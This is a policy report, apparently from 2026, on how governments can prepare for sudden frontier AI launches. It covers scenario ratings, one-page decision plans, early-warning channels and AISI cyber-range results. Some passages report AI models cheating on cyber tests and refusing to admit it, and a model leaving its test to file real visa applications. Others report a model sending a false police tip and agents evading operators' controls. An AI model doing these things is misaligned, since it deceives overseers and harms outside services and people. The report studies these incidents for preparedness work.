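Here A is the applicable gate, E is effectiveness and X is side effects. A government that worries most about catastrophe could instead count the global catastrophes in which a capability is both necessary and at least partly effective. None of these rules uses likelihoods, so officials don't have to agree on a forecast first. But the mix of scenarios still affects the result. If half are cyberattacks, capabilities for dealing with cyberattacks will tend to rank higher.

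### What the pilot found

The team rated the capabilities itself, without a panel of outside experts, and had time to rate only 13 of the 65, each at most twice. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries came near the top under nearly every decision rule. Both helped in almost every scenario but were rarely decisive. Mobilising institutions was rated decisive in just 4% of scenarios, while cutting off deployed models was rated decisive in 32%, the highest share of any capability rated.

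For all but one of the 13 capabilities, the raters judged that governments would mostly need to prepare in advance. The gap between what the scenarios required and what a government could improvise was 62% for loss of control but only 36% for cyber crises, where existing agencies and procedures can meet some of the need. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 at once, with no substitute for any of them, so a government that had built 11 could still fail.

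With so few ratings, the pilot is better evidence that the method is workable than that any particular capability deserves funding, and the team treats the ranking as tentative. The raters also assumed a generally competent government, so a real one would have to check what it can do. The method helps a government choose which capabilities to build but not when to use them, so the plan's triggers have to come from elsewhere.

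Two of the paper's recommendations cost little and look sound even if the scores change. A government should choose a lead institution for each kind of crisis in advance and check that it has working contacts with developers, software suppliers and allies.

### A worked example

It helps to build scenarios for a sudden announcement from yes-or-no questions that officials can answer within an hour. Three such questions are whether the developer is subject to the country's law, whether the model is already available to the public, and whether the government has tested it. The possible combinations of answers give eight scenarios. In each one, a developer has just announced a model that finds and exploits software flaws as well as the best human specialists.

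All the ratings in the table are illustrative. Each cell lists effectiveness first, then side effects, and a dash means the capability does not apply.

| Scenario | Under our law? | Available? | Tested? | Repair public computer systems | Warn operators of critical systems | Obtain early access for defenders | Test the model | Restrict access to the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | Yes | 2 / 1 | 2 / 1 | 3 / 2 | – | – |
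| 2 | Yes | No | No | 2 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 2 / 2 | 2 / 1 | – |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 2 / 1 | 2 / 1 | – | – | 3 / 2 |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | No | 2 / 1 | 2 / 1 | – | 2 / 1 | 3 / 3 |
| 5 | No | No | Yes | 2 / 1 | 2 / 1 | 2 / 2 | – | – |
| 6 | No | No | No | 2 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 2 | 1 / 1 | – |
| 7 | No | Yes | Yes | 2 / 1 | 2 / 1 | – | – | 1 / 2 |
| 8 | No | Yes | No | 2 / 1 | 2 / 1 | – | 2 / 1 | 1 / 2 |
| **No-regret count** | | | | **8** | **6** | **3** | **3** | **1** |

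Restricting access, for example, applies in the four scenarios where the public already has the model, but only scenario 3 counts. In two of the others, the developer is abroad, so a national ban would take the model from the country's own defenders while attackers elsewhere kept it. This gives it an effectiveness score of only 1. In scenario 4, nobody in government has tested the model. Officials cannot tell which functions are dangerous and must cut off everyone, including users who pose no risk, so the side effects score is 3.

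Warnings achieve little when the government has not tested the model and the public cannot use it, because officials can pass on almost nothing except the developer's own claims. Early access is rated as having moderate side effects because the model could leak from each new organisation that has access. A foreign developer that has never worked with the government has little reason to give it early access or let it test the model.

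Some of the totals depend on a single assumption. Repair scores 8 because every row assumes that public bodies can fix flaws fast enough to matter, and the backlog of unrepaired flaws in April is a reason to doubt that. If officials decided that repair teams could not keep up, effectiveness would drop to 1 in every row and the total would fall from 8 to 0. Restricting access scores 1 only if the developer can disable a dangerous function or cut off a particular group of users, and in June Anthropic could not cut off only foreign users.

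The rows are as useful as the totals because they show how the results change from one scenario to another. Scenario 6 resembles Canada's position in April, when the developer was foreign, the model was unreleased and, as far as is publicly known, Canada had not tested it. Only repair passes in that scenario. With an agreement to test the model, the country would be in scenario 5, where warnings and early access also pass. By these ratings, a country without a leading developer would gain more from a testing agreement than from a new power to restrict models. The count of 3 for testing understates this benefit because it doesn't include the gain from moving to a different scenario.

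The deployable gate also affects what governments should fund first. Officials can arrange a warning at short notice, as the US Treasury did in April, but no government could assemble a team of testers, set up secure computers and get a developer's consent in a day. Governments should therefore fund testing before warnings, even though warnings score twice as high.

### What a story adds, and what it hides

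A table of this kind doesn't show the order of events or what everyone else is doing in the meantime. A narrated scenario, a story with dates, people and motives, can show both. The best-known one about AI is *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in 2025. In it, an American company, OpenBrain, uses a model called Agent-4 internally to do AI research 50 times faster. OpenBrain isn't sure that Agent-4 shares its goals, but a Chinese competitor is only two months behind.

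The table would describe Agent-4 only as an unreleased model from a domestic developer, and the story shows why governments need more detail than that. In the story, the most important user is OpenBrain itself, so a trigger tied to public release would come too late, and a power to restrict public access would achieve nothing. The company would also resist switching the model off, because doing so would mean losing its lead.

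The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* recommends using stories like this to test proposals. Anyone proposing a policy should write a plausible scenario in which it improves the outcome, asking at each step what happens next and whether everyone involved is acting in their own interest. Laws that make developers liable for harm, for example, might prevent some risky releases, but would do little to help OpenBrain decide what to do about Agent-4. Retraining programmes look weak if AI can also do the jobs people retrain for.

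The group found a similar problem in its own work. In a draft of its next scenario, the United States and China agreed to pause AI development before either had a "superhuman coder", an AI that programs better than people. The writers then realised that much of the technology for checking such an agreement did not exist yet, so they added a crash programme to develop it.

Small details in a scenario can also expose a gap in what government can do. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) includes a story in which some employees of an AI company are worried about its new model but don't know whom in government to tell. The paper recommends a hotline staffed by people trained to recognise AI emergencies.

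Writing even a half-page invented story about a scenario can show that a rating is wrong. Suppose that in scenario 2 a domestic developer announces a model on Friday and plans to release it the following Wednesday. On Monday the government asks to test it. The developer agrees, but the two sides need until Wednesday to settle who may see the results, and the tests take ten days. The developer won't delay the release because a competitor is about to launch. Testing has an effectiveness rating of 2 in this scenario, yet the results arrive ten days after the public gets the model. An agreement signed months earlier would have saved two days, and one that also required the developer to hand over the model before announcing it could have saved the other eight.

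Stories are useful because they are vivid, but this also makes them misleading. The AI Futures Project warns that perhaps the biggest risk is anchoring, or relying too heavily on one scenario, because people think an event is more likely when they can easily picture it. Readers also can't tell from a story which details are well supported and which are guesses. Brookings' *Rise of the futurists* (2020) also warns that anchoring is more likely when planners use a single scenario.

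Officials who had planned only for *AI 2027* would have been ready for a secret model in a race with China, but the launches of 2026 were public, and the June shutdown began with a warning from one of the developer's investors. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's post raised another problem, that some leaders act on impulse and not in their country's interest. It is safer to use the table to choose capabilities and then write one-page stories for three or four of its rows, including at least one that officials consider unlikely.

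### A one-page plan

Once officials know which capabilities they want, they can write one page for each decision they may have to make. The entries on the right are illustrative and use the capability with the highest count in the example.

| Part | What to write | Illustrative entry |
|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | A condition that officials can confirm the same day | A developer announces a new model, and its own safety report or government testers show that it can break into a simulated company network without help |
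| **Decision** | A yes-or-no question, with the answer that applies if nobody decides | Should all public bodies start emergency repairs? Yes, unless the owner decides otherwise |
| **Owner** | One post and one deputy | The head of the national cybersecurity agency; the director of operations |
| **Authority** | The law, contract or agreement that lets the owner act | The agency's existing power to set repair deadlines for public bodies |
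| **Deadline** | A number of hours after the trigger | 24 hours |
| **Exit condition** | A condition that ends the step, and a date by which it ends anyway | Public bodies have repaired every flaw on the agency's priority list, or 30 days have passed and the owner has not renewed the order |

The trigger for telling the owner should be lower than the trigger for acting. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) recommends this for a hypothetical US government AI project, and it works equally well here. Under the illustrative plan, the owner might hear of any model that completes most of the simulated attack, which leaves time to prepare before one completes all of it.

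The message also has to arrive quickly. Hastings-Woodhouse describes CRITIC, a US system for urgent intelligence. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical reports took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. At the old speed, the owner in the example would lose more than a third of the 24 hours before hearing anything.

The owner should be a specific post rather than a department, so that someone can be reached at night. Britain already assigns each risk to a lead department, and it has started to revive its "War Books", manuals that once set out what each department would do as war approached. But Mengesha and colleagues could not find a body responsible for working out what all departments together would need in an AI crisis.

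If officials cannot fill in the authority line, they need a law or an agreement to close that gap before the next launch. Officials tend to forget the exit condition because they write the page with the start of a crisis in mind. If the page has no exit condition, they may have to negotiate the end of a restriction while users wait, as the US government and Anthropic did for much of June.

### When the event does not fit the plan

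A scenario can be useful even though the real event will differ from it in the details. Wasil and colleagues concede that reality never conforms perfectly to a scenario, and Britain's influenza strategy did not hold up for long against Covid-19, because assumptions about how one disease spreads can be wrong for another. An agreement on who may order emergency repairs is less fragile, since it applies whichever company announces the model. The illustrative page names no developer, model or country, so officials could have used it in April, June or September.

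A more serious objection is that a plan can commit officials to the wrong action or make them overconfident. Before Covid-19, for example, Britain had extensive planning guidance and a flattering review of its preparations. Rehearsals help expose overconfidence. The owner should also be free to depart from the default answer, as long as they record why.

Every page also needs an expiry date. The American planning scenarios from the 2000s continued to shape the official list of capabilities long after the threats had changed, and AI changes faster than most threats. If the length of task that models can complete keeps doubling every four months, it will grow eightfold between annual reviews. More realistically, officials could review the plan every four months and after any launch that sets off a trigger.

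## Getting early warning and checking the developer's claim

A trigger works only if officials hear about the model in time and can tell whether its developer's claims are true. Under the illustrative plan, for example, emergency repairs start when tests show that a model can break into a simulated company network. Somebody has to run those tests, preferably before the public gets the model.

### Ways to hear about a model early

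Developers sometimes give useful public warning, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra. Governments that don't want to depend on that have four other channels.

| Channel | Lead time | Coverage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Early access under the US order of 2 June 2026** | Up to 30 days before wider release | Cyber abilities of models whose developers take part | Developers can decline, and the results are classified |
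| **Reporting laws in California, New York, Illinois and the EU** | Possibly months for a few duties; none for those that start at release or after an incident | Developers above certain thresholds of size or computing power | Developers mostly report documents and accidents, not new abilities |
| **Regular interviews with developers' staff** | Possibly months | Whatever staff know and are willing to share | Depends on trust and candour |
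| **Testing by a public institute** | Days or weeks before release | Models that developers choose to submit | The developer or its home government can withdraw access |

### Early access in the United States

The order directed US agencies to design a classified test of models' cyber abilities and to set a threshold. A model that passes the threshold is a "covered frontier model", and the director of the NSA decides which models qualify. The developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. A draft in May had allowed 90 days, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). The White House called off signing that draft after technology figures, including Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, campaigned against it.

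Giving access is voluntary. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, note that the order rules out any licensing requirement and sets no penalty for staying out. A company that stays out might still find it harder to win government contracts. The NSA, however, can make its assessment without the developer's consent and may keep the result from the developer. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, objects that companies can neither see the benchmark nor contest the result (Breaking Defense, 2026).

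This secrecy makes the "covered" label a poor trigger for other countries' plans, because their governments may never learn that a model has received it. US officials also need a second trigger for models whose developers decline to take part. The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer could offer two days and still be cooperating.

The administration finished the framework for these reviews by its deadline of 1 August. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before a White House briefing on 4 August, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. A coalition of groups from left and right asked for it to be published. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, points out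 that the preview largely left out open-source developers. Early warning is especially important for their models because nobody can recall an open-weight model once it is released.

Developers appear to have used the process. Sam Altman said OpenAI had submitted GPT-6 Astra for review, according to CBS News. But companies don't have to disclose the results, or even whether they took part, so outsiders cannot tell how the government rated Astra or whether the review changed its release.

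Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported in November that the government's civilian testing centre has also stopped publishing its research and has no permanent head. The Commerce Department centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. State governments, hospitals and allies can no longer count on a public US assessment of whether a new American model is dangerous.

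### What developers must report by law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has applied since January 2026. Large developers must publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it. They must also tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York and Illinois followed with their own laws. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

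Most of these deadlines start too late to warn anyone about a new ability. One California rule could give earlier warning, because it requires large developers to send the state a summary, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. This is one of the few legal ways a government could learn about a model while only its developer has it. But a model could go from first internal use to public release between two summaries. The summaries also go to a state emergency office, so a national plan needs an agreement on who passes them to the cybersecurity agency, and how fast.

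The European Union has an even earlier signal, which can arrive before a model's training ends. Under its AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will use more than 10^25 computing operations in training. However, frontier models routinely pass that threshold, so officials learn that another large model is coming but not whether it is unusual.

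Accidents during training and testing may also give warning. In October, three US agencies issued ten voluntary practices for cases in which AI agents act without instruction and get around their operators' controls. One is to notify the government, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the leading developers have since agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. It is unclear whether these auditors will report their findings to any government before a launch.

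### Asking the people who build it

Wasil and colleagues proposed in 2024 that officials regularly interview developers' staff. Such interviews are still one of the easiest ways to learn about a model before its announcement. Worried developers already talk to governments, as they did before the launch of Mythos Preview and the December warning about encryption. Regular interviews would make these conversations depend less on personal contacts.

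Officials should put the same questions to several people at each company and compare the answers from month to month. They could ask, for example:

- What can your best internal model do that your best public model can't?
- Which of your own safety thresholds do you expect to reach next, and when?
- If you released the model tomorrow, whose systems would you want repaired first?

Staff may be bound by confidentiality or reluctant to embarrass their employer, so a reassuring interview is weak evidence. A worried one is more informative, because few people gain by telling a government that their own product is dangerous. (Some developers have been accused of exaggerating dangers to advertise their models, so even a worried answer needs checking.)

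### How Britain lost access and got it back

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models before release under voluntary agreements with their developers, and it tested GPT-6 Astra this way. Anthropic did not give AISI access to Claude Mythos 5.1, which came out on 1 September, although similar American bodies had access. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee chair that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the United States had the model.

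Three weeks later Anthropic and OpenAI launched more models. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share the new models with AISI until US authorities had tested them, according to a Politico report cited in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. A US official called this the policy for every new frontier model. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*, but British ministers never confirmed a wider loss of access.

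On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that he did not name all the models. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* describes the testing as a reversal of US policy. Asked whether AISI's access to the models would last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

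AISI's later work suggests that the recovery was real, at least for OpenAI. On 1 December it published tests of GPT-6.2 Astra, which had been released two weeks earlier. AISI ran the tests with the model's cyber safeguards switched off, which requires close cooperation from the developer.

Britain has the best-funded institute of this kind and years of agreements with developers, and it still missed at least one launch, so other countries should expect to do worse. In practice, a testing agreement needs the consent of the developer's government as well as the developer. Other countries' plans therefore need to cover what to do when access fails, such as asking an ally for its results or treating the model as dangerous until someone has tested it.

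### Questions for the first two days

Even with access, officials can't expect to complete a full test within two days. In AISI's December test, GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours, so a government that received such a model at the moment of the announcement would barely finish one round in that time. Unless testing began before the announcement, officials will have to base their first check on documents, phone calls and other people's results.

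One technically trained official should put the following questions to the developer on the first day, in this order, and check the answers with outside testers on the second:

1. Which tasks did the model complete, and who or what checked the answers?
2. Could the model have seen the problems or their solutions during training?
3. Which harness did it use, and how do older models score with the same one?
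4. How many attempts did it get, and does the score count all of them or only the best?
5. What did each success cost in money and time?
6. Which people did the developer compare it with, and did they work under the same conditions?
7. How often does it finish the whole task, at the length that matters to the plan?

Officials should start with the first two questions because a bad answer to either can make the rest unnecessary. If the developer won't answer, officials should treat the claim as unconfirmed but still take cheap precautions, because the model could be dangerous.

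### Faulty tasks and familiar problems

Benchmarks, the fixed sets of tasks used to compare models, can contain broken tasks. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of longer programming tasks, are broken. If all of these rejected correct programs, a perfect programmer would score only 70%, and a model that scored 65% would be much closer to perfect than it looked. If they accepted wrong programs instead, a score of 65% would overstate the model's ability. Officials therefore need to know which kind of error the broken tasks cause, and whether the model's gains remain after the developer removes those tasks.

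Public problems may also have been in the model's training data. A model that has memorised a solution can score well without being able to solve a similar problem in a hospital's software. New problems avoid this, which is one reason contest results from the summer of 2026 were convincing evidence of contest ability. Keeping problems private also helps. In July, the US standards agency NIST started a programme that tests models on data it withholds from developers, according to ExecutiveGov.

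### Harnesses, attempts and cheating

On the day GPT-6 Astra launched, the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for it on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that people can solve. Astra scored 62.7% on the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% on another that used OpenAI's own methods for managing the model's working memory. The first score is better for comparing Astra with other models, because they all use the same software, but the second is closer to what a skilled user or attacker could get out of the model.

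The number of attempts can change a score just as much. The security company Irregular found that Astra solved 20 of 22 short attack challenges at least once. On a harder set that involves real software and hardware, its success rates were much lower. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives these figures:

| Difficulty of challenge | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
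| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

A developer could honestly announce "20 of 22", "63%" or "0%" from this one assessment. Both models also did better on the Hard challenges than on the Medium ones, so people's difficulty labels don't reliably predict which problems models will struggle to solve. Governments shouldn't use "solves Hard challenges" as a trigger in their plans without checking which challenges those are.

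When a model cheats, for example by finding the answer instead of doing the task, evaluators also have to decide whether to count the run as a success, count it as a failure or throw it out. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI tested five frontier models on cyber tasks, that all five cheated, and that most would not admit it when asked. Somebody must therefore read the record of what the model did, since neither the final score nor the model's own account is enough. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher quoted by Associated Press, gives the simpler example of an AI agent that books the right flight but makes a serious mistake in the process, which a check of the booking would miss.

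### Cost and comparison with people

AISI's December results show why the list should include price. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on the test network cost $168 and took 15.4 hours, while the older GPT-6 Astra's cost $429 and took nearly three times as long, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Both models succeeded in every completed run, so comparing success rates alone would not have shown the improvement. At either price, a small criminal group could afford many attempts if it had a version of either model without safeguards.

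Comparisons between models and people are often weaker than they sound. Evaluators may have estimated how long experts would need instead of timing them. The people may have been students rather than specialists, and they may have had a few hours when the model had thousands of tries. Even METR's time horizons can depend heavily on method. In June METR gave three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol: 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours. It did not consider them robust.

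If a plan's trigger had been 40 hours, a normal working week, two of those figures would have started the plan but not the third. Officials should therefore specify the evaluator's method in the trigger, or require a second kind of evidence before taking an expensive step.

### Reliability over a long task

Which model has the longer time horizon can depend on the success rate used. In late 2025, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 50% success as 4 hours 49 minutes, compared with 2 hours 42 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. At 80% success, Opus had the shorter horizon, at 27 minutes compared with 32. Anyone who wanted a model to work unattended therefore had reason to prefer GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

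Long tasks are hard to complete reliably because small errors add up. Suppose a task has *n* steps, each with the same chance *p* of success, and one failure ruins the whole task. The chance of finishing is then

P = p^n

If a model has a 95% success rate on each of 20 steps, its chance of finishing the whole task is 0.95^20, or about 36%. Raising the rate for each step to 99% raises that chance to 82%. A gain of four percentage points, which would look minor on a benchmark of short tasks, therefore more than doubles the chance of finishing the long one. The formula is too pessimistic for real models, which can often notice and repair their mistakes, but a developer that reports only single-step success still leaves out the more important figure, the success rate on the whole task.

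Attackers can tolerate a much lower success rate than employers can. With a 36% chance of success per attempt, someone who can try five times has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts are independent and no failure alerts the defenders. A company that lets a model run its payroll unsupervised needs the first attempt to work. The same test result can therefore justify starting emergency repairs without being a good reason to expect job losses.

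### What AISI's network tests meant for policy

AISI tests how well AI models can attack simulated company networks, which it calls cyber ranges. In one range, The Last Ones, a model must complete 32 steps to steal data from a small, weakly defended network. AISI estimates that this would take human experts about 20 hours. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 runs. The Decoder reported that it completed an average of 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

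In May AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which succeeded in 6 of 10 runs. It also succeeded in 3 of 10 runs of Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system that no model had completed before (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

Chance could explain the difference between the two versions, because each had only ten runs. Three successes in ten are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, and six in ten with a rate from about 26% to 88%. The Cooling Tower result is better evidence of improvement. AISI limited the model to 100 million tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write, and results were still improving when the model reached that limit. Someone who could pay for more tokens might therefore have done better than 3 in 10.

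The important fact for policy was that a model could complete the entire attack at all. This result was a stronger reason to act than Anthropic's announcement alone, because it came from a public body and identified small organisations with weak defences as the ones at risk. It gave less reason to worry about well-defended banks, because the range had no defenders watching for intruders and no penalty for setting off an alarm. This evidence would have started the illustrative repair plan. Opus 4.6 got halfway through the attack on average, which would probably not even have triggered a message to the plan's owner.

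By December that reassurance about well-defended networks had weakened. AISI had built Zero Energy, a range with much stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both of those models took control in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The models had to form hypotheses about the network's defences, run experiments and build their own tools.

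This result does not prove that any company is now defenceless. Again, no human or AI team responded to the attack, and AISI had turned off one important Windows protection because it did not work well in the simulation. A badly configured router also let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. These flaws cast more doubt on the absolute result than on the large difference between the Astra models and their predecessor. According to Help Net Security, Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, similarly said the test did not show that AI could evade a capable security team, but told all organisations to revisit their risk assessments.

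Officials should also ask how long they have before open-weight models gain similar abilities. AISI found that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier on cyber tasks, compared with six to ten months in its 2025 tests. If the same lag applied to Mythos Preview, an open-weight equivalent would appear between August and November 2026. AISI cautions that its finding can't be used to predict whether open-weight models will match the more recent jumps. Four months is still a sensible deadline for repairs that must be finished before everyone has the ability.

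### Was Mythos a jump or part of a trend?

Sceptics thought Anthropic was exaggerating the danger of Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* describes the dispute, including two of the sceptics' arguments: OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did equally well on a range of cyber benchmarks, and its launch did not lead to a catastrophe.

The second argument is weak, because a launch without a disaster may only mean that safeguards worked or that few attackers had learned to use the model. The first is better, because GPT-5.5 soon became the second model to complete one of AISI's ranges, and AISI concluded that the gains were not limited to one family of models, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Mythos was also close to its competitors on short, separate tasks. It completed more than 85% of AISI's "Apprentice" challenges, about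 the same as GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6, according to UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It's Hyped Up to Be?*

But GPT-5.5's results don't show that progress was normal, since two companies can move ahead of a trend at nearly the same time. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* reports that AISI had revised this to 4.7 months by February 2026, and both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* calls Mythos Preview a step up at a time when cyber performance was already improving rapidly.

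The reliability calculation helps explain how both sides could disagree about the same model. If all 32 steps of The Last Ones were equally hard, finishing in 30% of runs would require a success rate of about 96.3% on each step. Finishing in 60% of runs would require only 98.4%. A model that improves steadily on single steps can therefore go quite suddenly from never completing an attack to completing one regularly. The evidence suggests that Mythos Preview is a real improvement, though probably a smaller one than its results on complete attacks imply.

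In the first week of a response, it hardly matters whether the model's ability jumped suddenly or grew steadily, because a network that the model can break into needs repair either way. The difference matters more when officials decide how much warning to expect next time. If models improve steadily at the single steps of a task, officials could see a threshold approaching, provided they keep testing between launches and track partial success. Real jumps would leave less time, so cautious officials should not assume that the next model will be only slightly better than the last.

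### From a finding to a step of the plan

Findings will often conflict in the first two days. Officials can act on the most worrying credible finding when the step is easy to take and reverse, such as issuing a warning. They can wait for stronger evidence before taking a disruptive step, such as cutting off users.

| Finding | Step of the plan |
|---|---|
| The claim rests on a contest, or on problems that the model may have seen in training | Record it and take no further action, unless the model is much cheaper or its developer is new to the frontier |
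| The developer won't explain the harness, attempts or cost | Treat the claim as unconfirmed, ask to test the model, and ask allies for their results |
| Older models score just as well with the new harness | Start repairs, because people may already have the ability; restricting the new model would achieve little |
| The model completes most of a simulated attack on a weakly defended network | Tell the owner of the repair decision |
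| The model completes that attack without help, even in a minority of runs | Start emergency repairs, warn operators and small organisations, and seek early access for defenders |
| The model takes over a well-defended network in most runs | Do all of the above, ask operators of critical systems to review their defences, and prepare a decision on restricting access |
| An open-weight model has the same ability, or soon will | Shorten the repair deadlines and don't rely on restricting access |
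| The model cheated, or left its test environment | Read the full record, correct the scores, and ask the developer how it contains the model |
| The model reliably completes long tasks that no machine can check, and outsiders confirm it | Start the plans for faster AI research and for lost programming work |

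## Assigning decisions and protecting computer systems in the first month

In June 2026 the US government had a warning about Fable 5, experts who supported the warning, and several senior officials willing to act, but the officials had not settled which of them was in charge. A finding about a new model leads to a step of the plan only if one person has the authority to order that step and knows the decision is theirs.

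The table lists the main decisions in the order they fall due. The owners are illustrative, and each country would substitute its own posts.

| When | Decision | Owner | Usual failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First hours** | Should the plan start, and who leads? | The head of the national cybersecurity agency, until the head of government's office names someone else | Several senior officials call the developer separately |
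| **First hours** | What should the public hear tonight? | The lead official's spokesperson | Officials reassure people about things nobody has checked |
| **First three days** | Should public bodies start emergency repairs, and which operators need a warning? | The head of the national cybersecurity agency | The warning names nothing to repair |
| **First three days** | Which outside experts should join? | The lead official's chief of staff | Nobody has vetted them or agreed terms with their employers |
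| **First month** | Which flaws come first? | One named engineer, leading a team from government and industry | The team fixes the easy flaws first because they raise the total fastest |
| **First month** | Should the emergency measures end? | The lead official | Nobody has set an end date |

Restricting the model itself is a separate decision that needs its own legal powers.

### The first hours

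One person should speak to the developer for the whole government and keep a written record. In June several senior officials spoke to Anthropic, and the two sides still disagree about what the government asked for and when.

The lead official must first find out whether a developer has announced a model or lost control of one. October guidance from three US agencies calls the second case a "control incident", according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. The agencies don't treat an event as primarily a control incident if an attacker tricked the AI agent into acting. They call an event a near-miss if it created a foreseeable risk of an incident but didn't become one.

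After an announcement, officials first want the developer to share the flaws its model has found with the people who can repair them. If there is a control incident instead, they first want the developer to stop the agent, keep the logs, and work out what the agent did before restarting anything.

Control incidents can look harmless at first. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August. The department processed none of them, and nobody had hacked anything, but the model had left its test and used a live government service.

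Another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the police in Philadelphia in July. The company noticed in late September and told the police in early October. A rule requiring a report within 72 hours would have little effect in such a case unless it stated when the 72 hours begin. If they begin when the developer notices the event, a developer that monitors its models badly gets more time than one that monitors them well. The plan should therefore ask developers for both the date of the event and the date they found it.

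### Who is in charge in the United States

In June President Trump issued two documents that divided up the government's work on AI security. The executive order of 2 June mostly covers cybersecurity. National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, or NSPM-11, covers the use and protection of AI by the military and intelligence agencies. Their main assignments, as Horizon summarises them, are:

| Body | Task |
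|---|---|
| **Treasury** | Lead a clearinghouse for software flaws |
| **NSA** | Decide which models count as covered frontier models, and help willing companies protect their technology |
| **CISA** | Order civilian federal agencies to strengthen their defences, and help others obtain defensive tools |
| **Director of National Intelligence** | Lead the collection and analysis of intelligence on foreign AI |
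| **State Department** | Help write a strategy for working with allies on threats from foreign AI |
| **Office of Personnel Management** | Recruit technical staff and create a reserve of outside experts |

Most of these assignments are sensible on their own, but they are long-term projects, and none makes one official responsible for the first day after an announcement. The executive order also gave no role to the National Security Council, which has traditionally coordinated security policy across departments.

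Within two weeks, the gap had led to a disagreement. Axios reported that Cairncross, the national cyber director, believed the Treasury had become too involved, while Bessent and his allies believed Cairncross was not acting urgently enough. Both complaints made sense. Bessent had the banks' trust and had received the warning from Amazon, but his department does not oversee AI testing. Cairncross's office had a broad mandate but only a few dozen staff.

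On 4 October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force named after the administration's new term for AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Scott Kupor of the Office of Personnel Management, and the group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Vance and Bessent are also members, according to Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026).

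The announcement left out CISA, as Geller (2026) noted the next day in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*. The omission was strange because CISA defends most civilian federal networks and works with the operators of power grids, hospitals and water systems. CISA did help write the October guidance, so the task force has not shut it out of the work entirely.

#### The task force's progress

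The task force adopted its charter at its first formal meeting on 15 October. That gave it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to send the president its recommendations, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Members asked the president's science advisers for a report on cybersecurity, biological risks, and the control of models, but did not discuss new laws or rules.

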